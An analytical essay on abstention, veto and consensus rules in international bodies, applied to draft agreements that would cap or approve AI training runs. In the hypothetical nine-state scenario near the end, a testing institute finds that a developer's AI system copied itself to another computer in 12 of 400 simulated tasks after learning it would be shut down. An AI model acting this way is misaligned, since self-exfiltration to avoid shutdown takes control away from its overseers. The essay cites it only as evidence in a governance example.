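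Students in the experiment earned the same for either kind of mistake, but a body that decides on dangerous activities would care more about wrongly approving one. The results are less clear about that kind of mistake. In simulations based on the students' voting habits, groups using majority with a veto chose wrongly about a fifth of the time when there were four blue balls and five red. Unanimity did slightly better in such cases, though the difference was not statistically significant.

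In the second version, 99% of the balls in the blue jar were blue, but only 30% of those in the red jar were red. This resembles a safety test that almost never raises a false alarm but misses most dangers. Even if the other eight balls are blue, one red ball makes the red jar more likely than the blue one, by odds of about 30 to 16. Unanimity and majority with a veto did about equally well, as the theory predicts. Simple majority did much worse because one student with a red ball could not stop the others.

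The results for constructive abstention are the least encouraging for the EU. In the main version of the experiment, the rule did hardly better than unanimity, although it is mathematically the same as majority with a veto. After seeing a red ball, 28% of students under constructive abstention chose "red" and so vetoed, compared with 2% when the veto had its own button. At the 28% rate, a group of nine with a blue jar would avoid a veto only about a third of the time. Bouton and colleagues doubt that experienced voters such as EU ministers would make this mistake, and they are probably right, since ministers know what a vote against does. But a minister may still prefer to vote no for other reasons, such as how an abstention would look to voters at home.

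No student had a private reason to block a decision either, so the experiments tested how well groups pool evidence under the rules, not how the rules work when some members have such a reason.

### How the EU rule differs from the model

Bouton and the same co-authors describe their rule as unanimity with constructive abstention in *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?*, a short article for a general audience. They suggest that the EU extend it beyond foreign policy to other sensitive matters, and that bodies such as NATO adopt it. But the EU's actual rule differs from the model in important ways.

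In the model, every dissent makes a proposal harder to pass. In the EU, according to a footnote in the article, only abstentions with a formal declaration count towards the one-third blocking threshold. The EU's rule therefore works like consensus for a minister who has doubts but makes no declaration.

A formal declaration also releases the state from applying the decision, whereas in the model a reform binds everyone. A state may therefore make a declaration just for the exemption. Austria abstained on weapons for Ukraine because of its neutrality, so its abstention was not evidence that the weapons would do harm. If enough states abstained for reasons like Austria's, they could defeat a proposal that nobody thought dangerous.

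In the model, every member's dissent has equal weight, which is appropriate if members' signals are equally reliable. The EU threshold also depends on population, so a small state's evidence counts for less than a large one's.

The Security Council is closer to the model, because abstentions there work like dissents and abstaining members are still bound by the decision. According to a tally that Bouton and colleagues cite, 300 of the 1,068 resolutions adopted between 1946 and 1997 passed even though at least one of the five permanent members did not vote in favour. They see this as evidence that the third ballot improves decisions. It lets the Council take more decisions, but it is harder to establish that they are better, and the abstainers' doubts about Libya proved justified.

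### When letting members stay out beats all-or-none

*Flexible Integration* (Harstad, 2006) compares two rules for a club in which some members want to start a project and others don't: an all-or-none rule, under which either every member takes part or nobody does, and a voluntary rule, under which each member chooses for itself.

Three quantities determine which rule is better. The first, h, measures how much members differ. It is the gap between what the keenest and the most reluctant members would gain from their own participation in the project. The second, e, is the extra benefit each participant receives from the others' participation if everyone joins. The third, q, is the benefit an outsider would receive if all the others joined. Harstad assumes that outsiders benefit no more from others' participation than participants do, so q is at most e.

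Under the all-or-none rule, a simple majority vote starts the project when the average member would gain from it. But the rule forces some reluctant members to join or stops some keen ones from going ahead. Under the voluntary rule, each member considers only its own gain, not the benefit to others, so too few join, as with the OECD's plan against tax competition. If e and q are equal and h is four times as large, participation falls short of the ideal by a quarter of the membership.

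Harstad then adds a shock that raises or lowers every member's gain, and compares the total benefit under the two rules over the whole range of shocks. The voluntary rule is better if

h(h + 4q)/4 > e(h + 3q).

If outsiders get nothing, q is zero and the condition reduces to h > 4e, meaning members must differ by more than four times the benefit they confer on each other. If outsiders get the full benefit, q equals e, and h has to exceed only about 3.5e. The threshold is lower because a voluntary project also benefits outsiders, while an all-or-none project has none, and this gain more than makes up for the extra free-riding that occurs when outsiders share the benefit.

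This comparison assumes that the all-or-none rule uses a simple majority. A higher voting threshold makes that rule worse, so the case for letting members stay out is stronger in a body that requires unanimity.

Combining two thresholds works better than using either alone. The project does not go ahead if too few members want to join, is compulsory for all if enough do, and is voluntary in between. If h is four times e, Harstad's formula makes participation compulsory once 62.5% of members are willing. The minimum discourages free-riding because the project may fail if a reluctant member stays out. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's emissions, so once the United States had refused, it could not take effect without Russia.

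The EU's blocking threshold can act as a minimum level of participation that keeps a project viable. In Bouton and colleagues' model, a similar threshold stops proposals when the evidence is against them. A threshold set to keep a project viable may be too high or too low for judging evidence.

Çelebi and Papaioannou (2022), in *International Unions and Integration*, instead assume that each country gains more from integration when the others integrate further. In their model, most countries prefer a union that sets a common minimum and lets members go further to a uniform union or no union. But if outsiders can integrate as closely as members do, the union falls apart, because no country has a reason to accept its obligations. An exemption that is too generous can therefore undermine a project even when members have little temptation to free-ride.

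Harstad's formula covers projects that help others, but a dangerous project may harm them. Suppose participation by everyone would cause harm d to each state, and outsiders would suffer as much as participants. Replacing both e and q with −d in the formula gives the same cut-off as before, so voluntary participation is better only if h is more than about 3.5 times d. Too many states now take part rather than too few, because each ignores the harm it does to others. If the possible harm is large compared with the differences among members, they do better to decide together for everyone.

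### Nine states and a dangerous dam

To apply these results to a safety decision, suppose a state in the river commission asks permission to build a large dam upstream. Each of the nine members commissions its own safety study, which is right 80% of the time whether the dam is safe or dangerous. The studies err independently. Before seeing them, the members think the dam is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

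A warning is four times as likely if the dam is dangerous (0.8) as if it is safe (0.2). Each warning therefore multiplies the odds of danger by four, and each favourable study divides them by four. With k warnings and 9 − k favourable studies, the odds of danger are 4^(2k−9).

A safe dam would bring a gain, and a dangerous one would cause a disaster with a loss many times as large. Approval is worthwhile only if the odds of danger, multiplied by the ratio of the loss to the gain, are less than one.

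| Warnings out of nine | Odds of danger | Approval is worthwhile if a disaster costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 262,144 | 262,144 times the gain |
| 1 | 1 to 16,384 | 16,384 times the gain |
| 2 | 1 to 1,024 | 1,024 times the gain |
| 3 | 1 to 64 | 64 times the gain |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 4 times the gain |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | a quarter of the gain |

If the loss from a disaster would be 100 times the gain from the dam, three warnings should block it. At 10,000 times the gain, two warnings should be enough, and at 100,000 times, one. At a million times, no result justifies approval, because even nine favourable studies leave the odds of danger at 1 to 262,144. Better studies would then help more than any voting rule, since nine favourable studies that were each right 90% of the time would reduce those odds to about 1 to 387 million.

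Suppose the loss from a dangerous dam is 100 times the gain from a safe one, and states with warnings abstain while the others vote yes. If three abstentions block the dam, the commission always makes the best use of its evidence. It approves 74% of safe dams and about one in 3,200 dangerous ones. No state would do better by voting differently, because this is the model's majority rule with a veto, except that it requires seven consents instead of five.

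Under plain unanimity, a state with a warning would reason like the doubtful member in the three-member example and vote yes about a quarter of the time. The commission would then approve about one in 3,600 dangerous dams, slightly fewer than before, but only 23% of safe ones.

If abstentions do not count and three states with warnings abstain, the dam passes by six votes to none. The chance of disaster is then 1 in 65, so the expected loss is about one and a half times the expected gain. If eight states with warnings abstain, the dam could even pass by one vote to none, when the odds of danger are 16,384 to 1. The abstaining states had enough evidence to prevent this, but their warnings do not affect the result under this rule.

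They could have vetoed the dam, but if abstentions have no effect on the result, members can express doubt only by veto, and the commission is back to plain unanimity. The commission has to count abstentions to keep the evidence without letting every doubt block the dam. A blocking threshold of three suits this example if the loss from a disaster would be between 64 and 1,024 times the gain. The threshold should be lower for larger disasters, and it falls to one when the loss is 100,000 times the gain. An abstention then works as a veto, and the commission refuses 87% of safe dams.

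### Shared evaluators, dishonest votes and disputed stakes

The odds in the table depend on nine independent studies. If three engineering firms each advised three states instead, and all three firms found the dam safe, the commission would have nine votes in favour but only three independent studies. The odds of danger would then be 1 to 64 instead of 1 to 262,144, so a potential loss 100 times the gain would justify refusing a dam that no state opposes. If only one firm warned of danger, its three states would abstain, and the table would give odds of 1 to 64 when the true odds were 1 to 4.

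Studies by different authors can also share a blind spot. Suppose one dangerous dam in fifty has a flaw that no available method can detect, so it looks exactly like a safe one. The odds of danger then can't fall below 1 to 50, however many favourable studies the commission collects. Adding more states to the vote would not help, but a new testing method might.

States may also vote dishonestly. If two of the nine would vote yes whatever their studies found, perhaps because they expect cheap electricity, only seven votes contain evidence. Two warnings among those seven put the odds of danger at 1 to 64, so the threshold should be two instead of three. A state that abstains to hold back a rival causes the opposite problem. If it is one of three abstainers, the eight honest states have given only two warnings, so the odds of danger are 1 to 256 and the commission would refuse a dam that it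 should approve.

In Bouton and colleagues' model, a member with a private reason to block always vetoes, so its motives do not distort the other votes. In practice, governments often want something less than a veto, and some can be persuaded to give way, as Orbán was in 2023. Approval is harder to buy when abstentions count against a proposal, because a sponsor that needs seven votes in favour has to persuade a doubtful state to vote yes, not just to abstain.

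Publishing the studies would also help, because other states could check them and see how strong the evidence is, which a ballot does not show. A warning from a study that is right 99% of the time multiplies the odds of danger by 99, which more than offsets three ordinary favourable studies. According to Bouton and colleagues, earlier experiments by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv found that letting people talk before voting made the voting rule matter much less. But members whose aims differ have reason to withhold or slant what they know. In a theoretical paper that Bouton and colleagues cite, David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen conclude that truthful discussion is especially difficult when each member has a veto.

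States may also disagree about how harmful a bad reform would be. Bouton and colleagues model this in a group of three. They calculate results for a fine grid of cases, and majority rule with a veto beats unanimity in all of them. But the ballots become harder to interpret. In one example, a cautious member dissents after a favourable signal and vetoes after an unfavourable one, while a less cautious member consents after a favourable signal and dissents after an unfavourable one. An abstention could therefore come from a cautious state with a favourable signal or a less cautious one with an unfavourable signal. A member that is cautious enough vetoes whatever its signal.

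In the river commission, a state just below the dam might put the harm from a disaster at 10,000 times the gain, while the others put it at 100 times. If two studies give warnings, the state below the dam should want to refuse and the others to approve, even though they all accept the same odds. A veto would let the most exposed state insist on its own estimate, while a threshold of three would impose the others' estimate on it.

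Members may also disagree about how likely danger was before any study. The table uses even odds. If members instead started with a 1% chance of danger, a potential loss of 100 times the gain would justify refusal only after five warnings rather than three. A state that wants the dam therefore has a reason to argue that such dams are usually safe.

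## Who can block under draft international agreements on AI

As of December 2026, no international body decides whether a developer may train a larger AI system, so no state can veto that training in another country. Researchers have drafted agreements that would create such a body, but the drafts differ on which states could block its decisions and on which rule applies when states cannot agree. That rule can matter more than who holds a veto.

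### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying the purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Exchanging views does not give either state a vote on which AI systems the other trains.

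Later meetings have not changed this. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Each army would apply this principle to itself.

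Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would first require both governments to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the September results. Approving each other's training runs would require much more disclosure than reporting incidents.

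### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, has published a treaty text that would require such disclosure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop anyone from building an AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task until it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

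The draft bans training that uses more than 10^24 operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as many, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). A developer planning a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. "Either may withhold approval or require modifications", and the clause does not require them to give reasons. A laboratory in Brazil would therefore need the consent of both the United States and China, while Brazil would have no say over American or Chinese runs.

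An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee the agreement and decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General, would run the agreement day to day, but either Council member could veto its decisions. The Council could invite other states to join its debates and share sensitive information with them, but they could vote only if it made them members. Scher and colleagues prefer a small Council because it can change the rules quickly.

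The effect of a state's refusal or silence would depend on the decision.

| Decision | If one Council state refuses | If it says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | The run does not start | The run does not start |
| Exempt an activity, such as medical AI, from the ban | The exemption fails | The exemption stands |
| Raise or lower the general limit | The limit stays as it is | Unclear |
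| Keep an emergency change beyond thirty days | The change lapses | Unclear |

The exemption in the second row comes closest to an approval to scale up. The technical body could let a developer exceed 10^24 operations for an activity that the Director-General considers safe, and the exemption would stand unless a Council member vetoed it, much as under the OSCE's silence procedure.

The last two rows are unclear because the draft does not define consensus, and the articles on the Council and on training do not mention abstention. If consensus means that no state objects, one state could raise the limit while the other abstained. If it means that both must agree, an abstention would work as a veto. This ambiguity matters more in a council of two than among the OSCE's 57 states. Consensus minus one would also make little sense with only two members, since it would let one government decide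 for the world.

Scher and colleagues say their Council emulates the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. But none of that board's 35 members has a veto, and it decides most matters by a majority of those voting. In June 2025 it declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against. Under MIRI's rule, China's vote alone would have blocked the decision.

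### When the same limit becomes weaker

Under the MIRI draft, either state can refuse to raise the limit, as a state with a safety objection would want, but either can also refuse to lower it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations two years from now would produce a system as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 operations today. A veto that keeps the limit unchanged would therefore let the permitted systems become more capable.

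The draft restricts research on better training methods to prevent this. If those restrictions failed, the limit would have to be lowered. The Director-General could lower it immediately if inaction posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. A government whose companies wanted the old limit back could restore it at that point by objecting to the approval.

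The emergency power is also not explicitly restricted to lowering the limit. Scher and colleagues presumably have reductions in mind, but a Director-General might try to raise the limit, arguing that a rival outside the agreement was catching up and that waiting was the greater risk. It is unclear whether a Council member could veto the change before the thirty days were up. By then, a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a type common in AI data centres, could have trained a system with about 1.3 × 10^25 operations while running at half its rated speed. That is 13 times the limit of 10^24, and the system would still exist after that limit was restored. Restricting the power to reductions would close this gap.

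### Rules built into chips

States could build the rules into AI chips instead of relying on inspectors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of hardware-enabled guarantees, describe chips with a secure processor that would prevent forbidden computations. Changing the rules would require new software, which could be installed on the processor only with the right digital signatures.

In the basic version of these drafts, a few major states or groups of states act as approvers, and all of them must sign any change. Smaller states could share one approver. Unanimity protects each approver against rules aimed at its own industry. But a new restriction needs the consent of the approver least worried about the risk, so adding approvers tends to make the system slower and more tolerant of danger.

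The alternative is a vote in which a change needs k of n votes, and large states may have several votes each. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, a state with four can block it, because the others have only six. Aarne and Petrie put the blocking share at n − k, which is three in this case, but a state with three votes could not block the change, because the others would have the seven they need. They expect major states to insist on a blocking share, because a hostile majority could slow down chips used mainly by one country or force a leading developer to share its technology. A state might still accept that risk if it wanted a check on any single power and did not know whether it would be the one outvoted.

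Each version of the chips' rules would also expire after, say, three months, and a chip without a valid version would shut down. If every approver had to sign each renewal, one could threaten to halt the world's AI chips unless it got what it wanted. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of approvers extend the current rules, but still require all of them to approve changes. The OSCE similarly kept operating without an agreed budget.

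If one signature were enough to extend a set of rules, a state could publicly sign a stricter set, then secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres. Requiring more signatures makes this harder but increases the chance that a group will withhold them as leverage. With three approvers and a majority needed to extend, any two could make demands of the third.

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting the rules expire if any approver refuses to renew them, at least for chips used to develop new AI systems. Developing new systems would then need the continuing consent of every major state. An approver with a safety objection could stop work that had already begun, whereas Russia and China could not stop the intervention in Libya once it was under way.

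Another version comes close to a stand-aside device. A chip whose rules had expired would fall back on a permanent, more restrictive set that allowed ordinary use but not advanced research. A state outvoted on new rules could decline them and accept these limits instead. Standing aside would carry a penalty, unlike the Swiss and Luxembourg abstentions at the OECD, and the other states could still go ahead under rules that the abstaining state thought unsafe. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject being shut out of advanced research indefinitely, and think the fallback would be technically very hard to build into early versions.

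### A limit with an end date

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how states would decide to relax a limit they had already accepted. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training computation, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. He surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end, though most dealt with what happens when one state wants to leave.

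Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would then have to agree to them. Finke does not let the organisation impose them because some governments worry about AI more than others, and conditions set without the parties' consent could be too lax or too strict.

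If all 33 parties had to agree, any one of them could block the conditions. In case that proves unworkable, Finke suggests naming a subset of signatories whose agreement would be enough. Like consensus minus one, this would allow a decision over a party's objection, but it would not require any misconduct, and every state would know before signing whether its objection would count. A small state that joined because it feared an accident might have no vote on the decision that most concerned it.

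Finke's end date also changes the effect of a deadlock. If the parties could not settle on conditions after five years, they could agree to extend the cap for two more years or end it. He does not say what happens if they agree on neither, but a five-year agreement would presumably lapse. A government that wanted larger training runs could then get them by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing an extension. The end date on the Gaza force helps the states that doubted the force, whereas an end date on a cap would help the states that want to remove the cap. Extending the cap automatically unless all parties agreed to lift it would favour cautious governments, but some governments might then refuse to sign.

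A state could also leave after four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. Finke chose that period so that signatories could respond if an outsider began to catch up, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A signatory that wanted to raise the cap but was vetoed might also cite extraordinary events and leave, in which case the veto would delay it by only a few months.

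### Approval by national regulators

Belfield would leave approval of training runs with national governments. He expects regulators to start by requiring notice of very large runs, and perhaps later to approve each one in advance. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check the regulators' systems, and states without its certification could not import the most advanced chips. A government worried about a training run abroad could complain that the regulator there was not meeting the agency's standards, but it would have no vote on the run.

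He also proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs. Partners could raise safety objections inside the project, but China would at first be outside it and would need a separate agreement. Finke notes that if a cap could end only once a global project included a particular state, that state would have considerable power to keep the cap in force by staying out.

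### How states have dissented on AI so far

Governments have already disagreed publicly over AI declarations and a scientific panel, none of which needed the dissenters' consent. In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain, but China did not sign the ministerial statement at the next summit, in Seoul.

In February 2025 about 60 countries signed a declaration in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text was not clear enough on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation. The list of signatories does not show that the two governments had different objections.

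All three countries and more than 80 other signatories endorsed a declaration in New Delhi a year later. Its commitments were voluntary, and the American delegation said there that it totally rejected global governance of AI. That same month, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in Spain on military AI endorsed its principles, but the United States and China, the two states to which MIRI would give a veto, did not.

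At the United Nations, a dissenter can make its position clearer by voting. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create an independent scientific panel on AI. In February 2026 the United States asked for a vote on the panel's 40 members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but the Assembly decides by majority, so the panel went ahead.

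## An AI scale-up vote in which one state stands aside

Researchers have written about vetoes, expiry dates and dissenting footnotes in AI bodies, but none appears to have examined what happens when a state with a safety objection stands aside in a vote to approve a scale-up. The votes below are hypothetical, and the conclusions are inferred from the voting rules and from what governments have done in other fields.

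### Nine states and one worrying test

Suppose nine states have capped training at 10^26 operations, and a developer in one of them asks to use ten times as many. On 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their rated speed, the training would take nearly eight months. Another member's testing institute found that the developer's previous system, in 12 of 400 simulated tasks, copied itself to another computer after learning that its operators meant to shut it down. The institute can't tell whether a larger system would do this more often. The other eight states, including the developer's own, favour the request.

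| Rule | What the dissenting state does | Does the run go ahead? | What the dissenting state escapes | What happens to its test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain unanimity | Votes no | No | Nothing, as there is no decision to apply | It may keep them secret |
| EU-style abstention | Abstains with a formal declaration | Yes | Applying the decision, and perhaps paying for it | It may keep them secret, and nobody has to answer them |
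| OSCE-style consensus minus one | Objects | No, because it has violated nothing | Nothing, as there is no decision to apply | It may present them at the meeting |
| Security Council-style abstention | Abstains | Yes, by eight votes to none | Nothing | It may present them when explaining its vote, but nobody has to answer them |

Under plain unanimity the dissenting state can stop the run without giving reasons. The developer might then never learn what the institute found, and could repeat the fault in systems below the limit.

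Under the EU's threshold, abstentions block a decision only if they come from at least a third of the members, representing at least a third of the population. That would take at least three of the nine states, so a single abstention would not change the result. The abstaining state would not have to host part of the training run or, if the rules followed those for military operations, pay for inspections. But it would accept a duty not to impede the run. Banning exports of a part that the developer could not buy elsewhere would probably breach that duty, so the state might have less influence after standing aside than before the vote.

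A state that reports a worrying test has violated nothing, so the others could not use consensus minus one to override its objection. The rule would apply to a member that had secretly trained a system above the limit, but under the OSCE's version the other eight could only condemn the offender, not shut down its data centre.

The nine could drop the misconduct condition and ignore one objector. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) calls such a rule "unanimity minus a constant" and reports no definitive example of its use, although the renewable energy agency's allowance for two objectors fits the description. The run would go ahead despite the state's objection, and the state would be exempt only if the rules provided for it.

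Under the Security Council's three-fifths requirement, the request would need six of the nine votes, so one abstention would not defeat it but four would. The abstaining state would still have to carry out the decision, for example by letting inspectors cross its territory. Voting no would not stop the run either, unless the state had a permanent member's veto.

### What an exemption is worth

Suppose each participating state would pay $100 million towards inspections, and each of the nine states would gain $500 million from the new system, whether or not that state took part. A disaster would cost each state $100 billion, so if the institute's results imply a 1% chance of disaster, each state's expected loss is $1 billion.

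| The dissenting state's choice | Benefit | Inspections | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes yes | $500 million | −$100 million | −$1,000 million | −$600 million |
| Stands aside | $500 million | 0 | −$1,000 million | −$500 million |
| Vetoes the run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Standing aside saves the state $100 million but leaves its expected loss of $1 billion from a disaster unchanged. If the other eight think a disaster is practically impossible, each expects to gain $400 million. If the institute is right, each should instead expect to lose $600 million, and the nine together should expect to lose $5.3 billion. The test results therefore matter much more to the group than the exemption does to the dissenting state.

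The value of an exemption would depend on the state's objection. A government that did not want to help build a system for foreign armies could stand aside with a clear conscience, much as Austria did over weapons for Ukraine. If it feared that the system would destroy jobs or spread false news at home, an exemption that let it ban the system from its own market would remove part of the danger. But the ban could not keep out a disease designed abroad with the system's help, or stop a stolen copy from attacking the state's hospitals over the internet.

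### When the United States and China are the only members

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin with a council of two. China has about 1.4 billion people and the United States about 340 million, so a third of their combined population is about 580 million. China alone would meet the EU's one-third population threshold, and the United States would not.

| Who abstains with a declaration | Share of members | Share of population | Result |
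|---|---|---|---|
| China | 50% | About 80% | The run fails |
| The United States | 50% | About 20% | The run goes ahead |

China's abstention would stop an American run, but if the United States abstained on a Chinese run, China could approve it alone. The United States could still block a run by voting no, but only China could block one by abstaining. An American government would be very unlikely to accept this. Weighting the votes by AI computing capacity would probably reverse the advantage, because the United States has far more AI chips, and China would then object.

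Counting members equally would not help, since in a council of two an abstention either works as a veto or lets the other state decide alone. Three-fifths of two is more than one, so under the Security Council's three-fifths rule both states would have to vote yes, and an abstention would be a veto. Only a larger body can set its threshold between these extremes.

A two-member body would also leave the dissenting state's test results to be judged only by the government whose company wants to go ahead. In the nine-state body, seven other governments could examine them. Excluding the applicant's vote, as the Permanent Court did with the parties in the Mosul dispute, would not solve the problem, because nobody would be left to vote if the dissenting state then stood aside.

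### Whether standing aside withdraws an objection

Stand-aside devices may make an objection cheaper to buy off. In the nine-state example, the dissenting state is $500 million better off vetoing than standing aside, and $600 million better off vetoing than voting yes. So the developer's government would have to offer more than $500 million for an abstention, but more than $600 million for a yes. The difference is larger if the dissenting government would be embarrassed to defend a yes at home. Orbán would probably not have voted to open membership talks with Ukraine for anything the EU was willing to offer, but he left the room so that the other leaders could approve them.

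Standing aside also removes the others' main reason to answer an objection. A developer facing a veto has to change its plans, persuade the objector or give up. Once the state has abstained, the developer can ignore the 12 failed tests. Russia and China abstained on Libya with their questions unanswered and then could not insist on answers. Bolivia's experience in Cancún complicates this argument. It formally objected but could not block the decision, and it got no answer and the official record left out its reasons.

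Governments may also feel pressure to stand aside, because a veto looks unreasonable when abstention is possible. The 11 EU governments that wrote to Kallas in 2026 were hoping for roughly this effect. The pressure is useful against a government that is holding up a loan over an oil pipeline, but it is more dangerous when a state has awkward evidence that it can't fully explain.

The opposing argument is that abstention can reveal doubts that plain unanimity would hide. Twelve odd results in 400 tests may not seem strong enough to justify stopping everyone else. A state that can only veto or agree might well agree, and the others would never hear about the tests. Bouton and colleagues' voting model predicts that states with warnings will sometimes vote yes under unanimity for this reason. Abstention lets them show their doubts without claiming to be certain, and even an unexplained abstention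 reveals more than joining a consensus. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) argues that a record of agreement can conceal what members wanted, how they influenced the decision and what they gave up by accepting it.

Which effect is stronger depends on what governments would have done if they could not abstain, and the earlier cases differ. Switzerland said that it had seriously considered vetoing the OECD's plan on tax competition, so its abstention probably replaced a veto. Cyprus would probably have let the Kosovo mission go ahead anyway, and Belgium would probably have done the same with the sanctions on Russia, so their abstentions revealed objections that a yes would have hidden. Russia's case is less clear because its president and prime minister disagreed in public about whether to abstain on Libya.

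None of these governments abstained mainly because it thought the decision would endanger the whole world. Bolivia came closest to making that argument, and it refused to stand aside. Most of the EU states that had opted out of growing genetically modified maize also kept voting against it, though not all on safety grounds. This suggests an exemption alone won't stop a government convinced of a danger from objecting. The governments most likely to withdraw an objection are those with uncertain evidence or something to gain. Their evidence can still matter, since a warning from just one of nine independent studies can justify refusal if the possible loss is large enough.

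Allowing a state to stand aside could bring its doubts into the open without letting them affect the decision. That would still be somewhat better than silence if the state presented its results before the vote, when others could change their minds. A state that had accepted money to stand aside would have little reason to present them early.

### What a veto would cost

Plain unanimity would avoid these problems, but a government can use a veto for purposes unrelated to safety, and some AI proposals are designed for such uses. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto on training runs that go beyond the existing frontier. The veto would give states that are behind in AI the leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology, though they do not expect states to use it regularly. Such leverage may be a good way to keep the peace, but a veto on a particular run may then be weak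 evidence of whether the run is safe.

A lagging state could also present a demand for technology as a safety objection. The 12 test failures might be genuine, or the institute might have chosen tasks to produce them. Finke warns of a similar problem with conditions for relaxing a limit, since someone who wants to keep the limit may spend money to prevent them from being met even after AI development has become safe.

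States that cannot get approval may also leave the agreement or cheat. Aarne and Petrie analyse this with a simple model of two rival blocs. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and winning an AI race is worth W. Losing the race is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe, which happens with probability p if they race. If a bloc that breaks the agreement first has a probability q of winning, it does better to stay as long as

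W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

With W = 1.5 and p = 10%, a bloc should stay in the agreement unless breaking it would give the bloc more than about a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think inspections could detect cheating fast enough to make such good odds unlikely.

In their model, staying is always worth the same. Suppose repeated vetoes cut that value to 0.8 for a bloc that keeps losing the benefits of larger systems. The cut-off then falls to about 59%, so the bloc needs much less confidence in its lead to find leaving attractive. Softening the rule would help keep it in. But if the softer rule let through runs with a 10% risk of catastrophe, staying would be worth only 0.9 to everyone, and the cut-off would be about 67%. Softening therefore makes the agreement more stable only if the runs it lets through are reasonably safe.

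Governments have left agreements over limits they could not get changed. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because, as Finke recounts, President George W. Bush said it hindered the development of missile defences. Japan's withdrawal from the International Whaling Commission is a closer parallel. In 2018 Japan proposed that the commission open the way to commercial whaling again, and lost the vote 41 to 27. It left the following year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

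Overriding a state can also drive it out of an organisation. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* cites an argument by the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli that, where nobody can enforce an organisation's decisions, members may respect only unanimous ones, because a state that loses a vote can ignore the result. Standing aside avoids both dangers in the short run, since the developer gets its approval and the dissenting state has not lost a vote. This is probably the best argument for standing aside, and it explains why governments might choose it even if it handled evidence badly.

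### How the IPCC records differing views

Requiring the dissenting state to publish its reasons, and the other states to answer them, would improve a stand-aside device. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, has procedures for part of this. Scientists write its reports, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

The IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 2013) require members to make every effort to reach consensus. If they can't agree on a report, they must explain their differing views and, if anyone asks, record them. Differences about science go into the scientific document where appropriate, and differences about policy or procedure go into the report of the meeting. A reader can therefore see whether a government disputes the evidence or the panel's handling of it.

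IPCC procedures also require report authors to identify differing views that have significant scientific or technical support, together with the arguments for them. After the panel accepts a report, it publishes the drafts, the comments from experts and governments, and the authors' responses, so a government that raises a technical point during the review can expect a public reply.

Some recorded dissents are easier to check than others. *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025), by the panel's chair, gives two examples from a 2007 report. Austria's footnote says only that it "could not agree" with a statement about how much electricity nuclear power could supply by 2030. Tuvalu's footnote disputes a reference to the "low costs" of protecting and planting forests. It cites a page of the underlying report on which the costs rise significantly, so a reader can check the objection.

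Recording disagreements has not ended deadlock. Saudi Arabia and the United States attached long reservations to the panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, but let it through. By May 2025, according to Skea, governments had failed at three meetings in a row to agree on a schedule for the next set of reports. Recording a disagreement helps when the others can carry on regardless, but a schedule has to be the same for everyone.

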